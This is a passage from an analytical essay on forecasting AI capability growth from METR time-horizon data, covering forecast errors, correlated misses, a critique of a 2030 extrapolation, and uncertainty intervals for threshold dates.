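| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Highest estimate (April 2026) | 3.2 hours | 6.0 hours | 17.4 hours |

Both forecasts were too low, and the fitted line was much further off. Using it meant assuming that o3's lead over the trend would fade, but later models extended that lead. The size of the errors for Opus 4.6 also depends on the choice of analysis. METR's lowest re-estimate for that model was a little over five hours, which would make the forecast from o3 almost exact but leave the fitted line too low by half.

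The April result was outside the range implied by the published uncertainty in the doubling time. Even at the fast end of Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval, 166 days, extrapolating from o3 gives a time horizon of about 8 hours. An error of this size is plausible under Farmer and Lafond's formula. With six years of data and a typical yearly shock of one doubling, the formula gives a typical error of about 1.1 doublings for a forecast one year ahead. The actual error was 1.5 doublings, and an error at least that large, in either direction, should happen about one time in seven. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the true error could be smaller or larger.

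Other forecasts have also been too low. The UK AI Security Institute's first doubling time for cyber tasks soon looked too slow, and newer models appear to have passed the ceiling implied by the S-curve of Ge and colleagues. Panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, have underestimated progress on benchmarks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026, though nobody can score either date yet.

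It would be easy to conclude that AI forecasts are biased towards slow progress, but these misses are far from independent. Under a random walk, a shock that arrives soon after the forecast stays in every later error. Leaving aside uncertainty about the growth rate, errors at horizons $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ share the first $\tau_1$ periods of shocks, so their correlation is

$$\frac{\tau_1 K^2}{\sqrt{\tau_1 K^2}\,\sqrt{\tau_2 K^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}}.$$

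The first and last rows of the METR table are about seven and twelve months after o3, which gives a correlation of 0.79 between them. The three rows therefore count as little more than one miss. Forecasts by different people for the same period have a similar problem, because one burst of progress makes them all too low. Epoch AI's tests on unseen data mostly cover the same burst.

Testing whether a forecaster's intervals are wide enough takes several independent forecasts. If intervals that should contain the outcome 80% of the time contain it only half the time, five independent outcomes would all fall inside their intervals about 3% of the time, so five successes in a row would be fairly good evidence against such poor intervals. Collecting five independent two-year forecasts on a single indicator takes ten years of data. Farmer and Lafond could pool data from 53 technologies, but AI forecasters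 are nearly always predicting the same technology.

### A projection to 2030

O'Neill and colleagues' paper contains a typical long extrapolation. It argues that economic growth as a goal makes AI more dangerous, and uses METR's data to show how fast AI is improving. The steps were:

1. Take METR's 80% time horizons for 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025.
2. Keep the ten whose names contain "gpt".
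3. Divide each horizon by GPT-4's and take logarithms.
4. Fit a straight line against release date, which gives a doubling time of about seven months.
5. Extend the line to the end of 2030.

The projection is that AI in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but neither the chart's caption nor the method description gives an uncertainty interval for the 2030 figure.

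The projection for the end of 2030 already depends on whether it starts from the fitted line or from GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 65 months before the end of 2030, which is time for about 600-fold growth at seven months per doubling. The projection from the fitted line implies only 200-fold growth from GPT-5, because GPT-5 lies well above the line and the projection assumes that its lead will disappear. If the lead lasts, the projected value is three times as high.

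A proper interval should account for future shocks and uncertainty about the growth rate. The data cover 6.8 years and the forecast extends 5.1 years beyond them. If the typical yearly shock is one doubling, the variance is $5.1 + 5.1^2/6.8 = 8.9$, so the typical error is 3.0 doublings and a 95% interval extends 5.9 doublings, or a factor of almost 60, in each direction. The interval around a forecast of 5,000 times GPT-4 then runs from under 100 times to nearly 300,000 times, without allowing for the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond found in practice.

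Measurement error widens the range further. Every figure is relative to GPT-4, so if METR's 80% horizon for GPT-4 is half the true value, the 5,000 becomes 2,500. GPT-2 has even more influence because it came out three years before the next model in the sample and accounts for about 60% of the spread in release dates that determines the slope. It could manage tasks of a second or two, and doubling its recorded horizon would cut the 2030 forecast, which is about work lasting weeks or months, by more than 40%.

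Selecting models by name is hard to justify. It leaves out OpenAI's o3 but keeps five versions of GPT-4, which add little information about long-run growth because they came out within 14 months of one another. The selection makes little difference to the slope here, since O'Neill and colleagues' own fit to all 32 models gives a similar doubling time. The start date matters much more. Malo and colleagues used METR's 50% horizons and only frontier models released since 2023. The table extends each growth rate from November 2025 to the end of 2030.

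| Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten GPT models since 2019 | About 7 months | 440-fold |
| All 32 models since 2019 | 6.8 months (6.0–7.8) | 520-fold (230 to 1,200) |
| Frontier models since 2023 | 4.2 months (3.4–5.1) | 23,000-fold (4,500 to 330,000) |

The last two intervals don't overlap. Each measures how precisely the slope fits one set of models, but doesn't include the risk of choosing the wrong set. Malo and colleagues call their projections an extrapolation and note that the bands leave out uncertainty in METR's tasks.

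The data also can't support the phrase "5,000 times as capable". The number is a ratio of task lengths, and Nguyen and Fithian showed that equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in ability. A forecast that the 80% horizon will be 5,000 times GPT-4's can be tested, but nobody has defined what "5,000 times as capable" would mean.

The paper's broader claim, that many AI measures grow exponentially, also has a selection problem. O'Neill and colleagues fitted exponential curves to 298 data series and kept the 158 that met four conditions, including a positive doubling time and an R-squared of at least 0.5. They then chose 12 of these for the chart, which therefore could not have included any flat, falling or erratic series.

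### Which conclusions fail

Spurious trends and understated errors affect projections one year ahead the least, because the growth rate contributes so little to the error over that period. With six years of METR data, the central forecast for the following year is a 3.4-fold rise in the time horizon, and halving the growth rate would still leave a rise of more than 80%. This central estimate is usable if it starts from the latest measurement instead of the fitted line, but the interval around it needs correcting. With a typical yearly shock of one doubling, the interval should run from no progress to a 15-fold rise. Even with an interval this wide, the chance that next year's best model will have a longer horizon than this year's is about 95%.

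Forecasts of when a distant threshold will be reached are much less certain. A horizon of 167 hours was 6.5 doublings beyond o3's, and the central forecast for reaching it was December 2028. With the same shocks, an 80% interval runs from about August 2027 to August 2031, or from roughly mid-2027 to the end of 2032 after allowing for the larger errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Kwa and colleagues gave a narrower range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

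The central date isn't stable either. By April 2026, the highest measured horizon had covered half of those 6.5 doublings in one year. Counting forward from that measurement gives February 2028 at 207 days per doubling, or June 2027 at Malo and colleagues' 129 days. A forecaster can defend "probably within several years, if the trend continues", but not a particular year, and naming a quarter is false precision.

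With a leading indicator, the artefacts can undermine the claim itself. If the relationship is spurious, widening the interval doesn't help, because there is no true effect to capture and the central estimate describes only a coincidence. Most of Welch and Goyal's predictors failed despite having theory and decades of data behind them. A claim that chip sales or research spending predicts capability two years later typically rests on two or three separate two-year periods. It is sensible to leave the indicator out of a forecast until it has predicted later data better than the average past growth rate does. Evidence from experiments that vary compute is an exception.

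Acceleration is an intermediate case. On tasks with checkable answers, the direction of the change is reasonably well supported, but its size and duration aren't. A forecaster has to decide whether to use the recent growth rate anyway, and the variance formula can help. Suppose that growth rose by $\Delta$ doublings a year two years ago and the data cover six years. The six-year average is then too low by $2\Delta/3$, which adds an error of $2\Delta\tau/3$ to the forecast. Using only the last two years removes this error but raises the growth-rate term in the variance from $K^2\tau^2/6$ to $K^2\tau^2/2$. The two approaches are equally accurate when

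$$\left(\frac{2\Delta\tau}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{K^2\tau^2}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = 0.87K.$$

If the typical yearly shock is one doubling, the recent rate gives better forecasts only when growth has risen by more than about 0.9 doublings a year. METR's original horizons imply a rise of 0.5 or 1.9, depending on which period includes the plateau after GPT-4 Turbo. One estimate is below that threshold and one is above it, so the data don't show which rate to use. Averaging the two forecasts is a reasonable compromise, loosely supported by Rapach and colleagues' results. This reasoning doesn't justify applying the fastest recent rate for a decade.

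### Earlier dates as well as later ones

Correcting a standard error that is too small widens the forecast interval without moving the central estimate. Dates much earlier than that estimate become more likely, as do much later ones, so the correction is not a reason to expect slower progress, although people often cite statistical flaws like these as one.

In the forecast from o3, if the only uncertainty is Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time, the horizon reaches 167 hours between March 2028 and July 2029, and the chance of reaching it before 2028 is below 2.5%. Adding future shocks and a more realistic uncertainty about growth raises that chance to about 19% and leaves a 14% chance that the horizon is still shorter than 167 hours at the end of 2030. For an organisation that needs two years to prepare, the higher chance of an early arrival matters more than the chance of a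 late one.

In calendar time, the 80% range runs from 16 months before the central date to 32 months after it. The late side is longer because shocks have more time to build up on paths that take longer to reach the threshold. This makes the average date later than the median, even though the early dates may matter more for planning.

A 19% chance of an early date justifies preparing for that date but not expecting it. Presenting only the early end of a wide interval as the forecast is the same mistake as presenting only the late end. Some flaws also bias the central estimate in one direction. If METR has overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, correcting those lengths moves the date later, while starting from the latest model instead of the fitted line has so far moved it earlier. Analysts have to justify each such correction with its own evidence.
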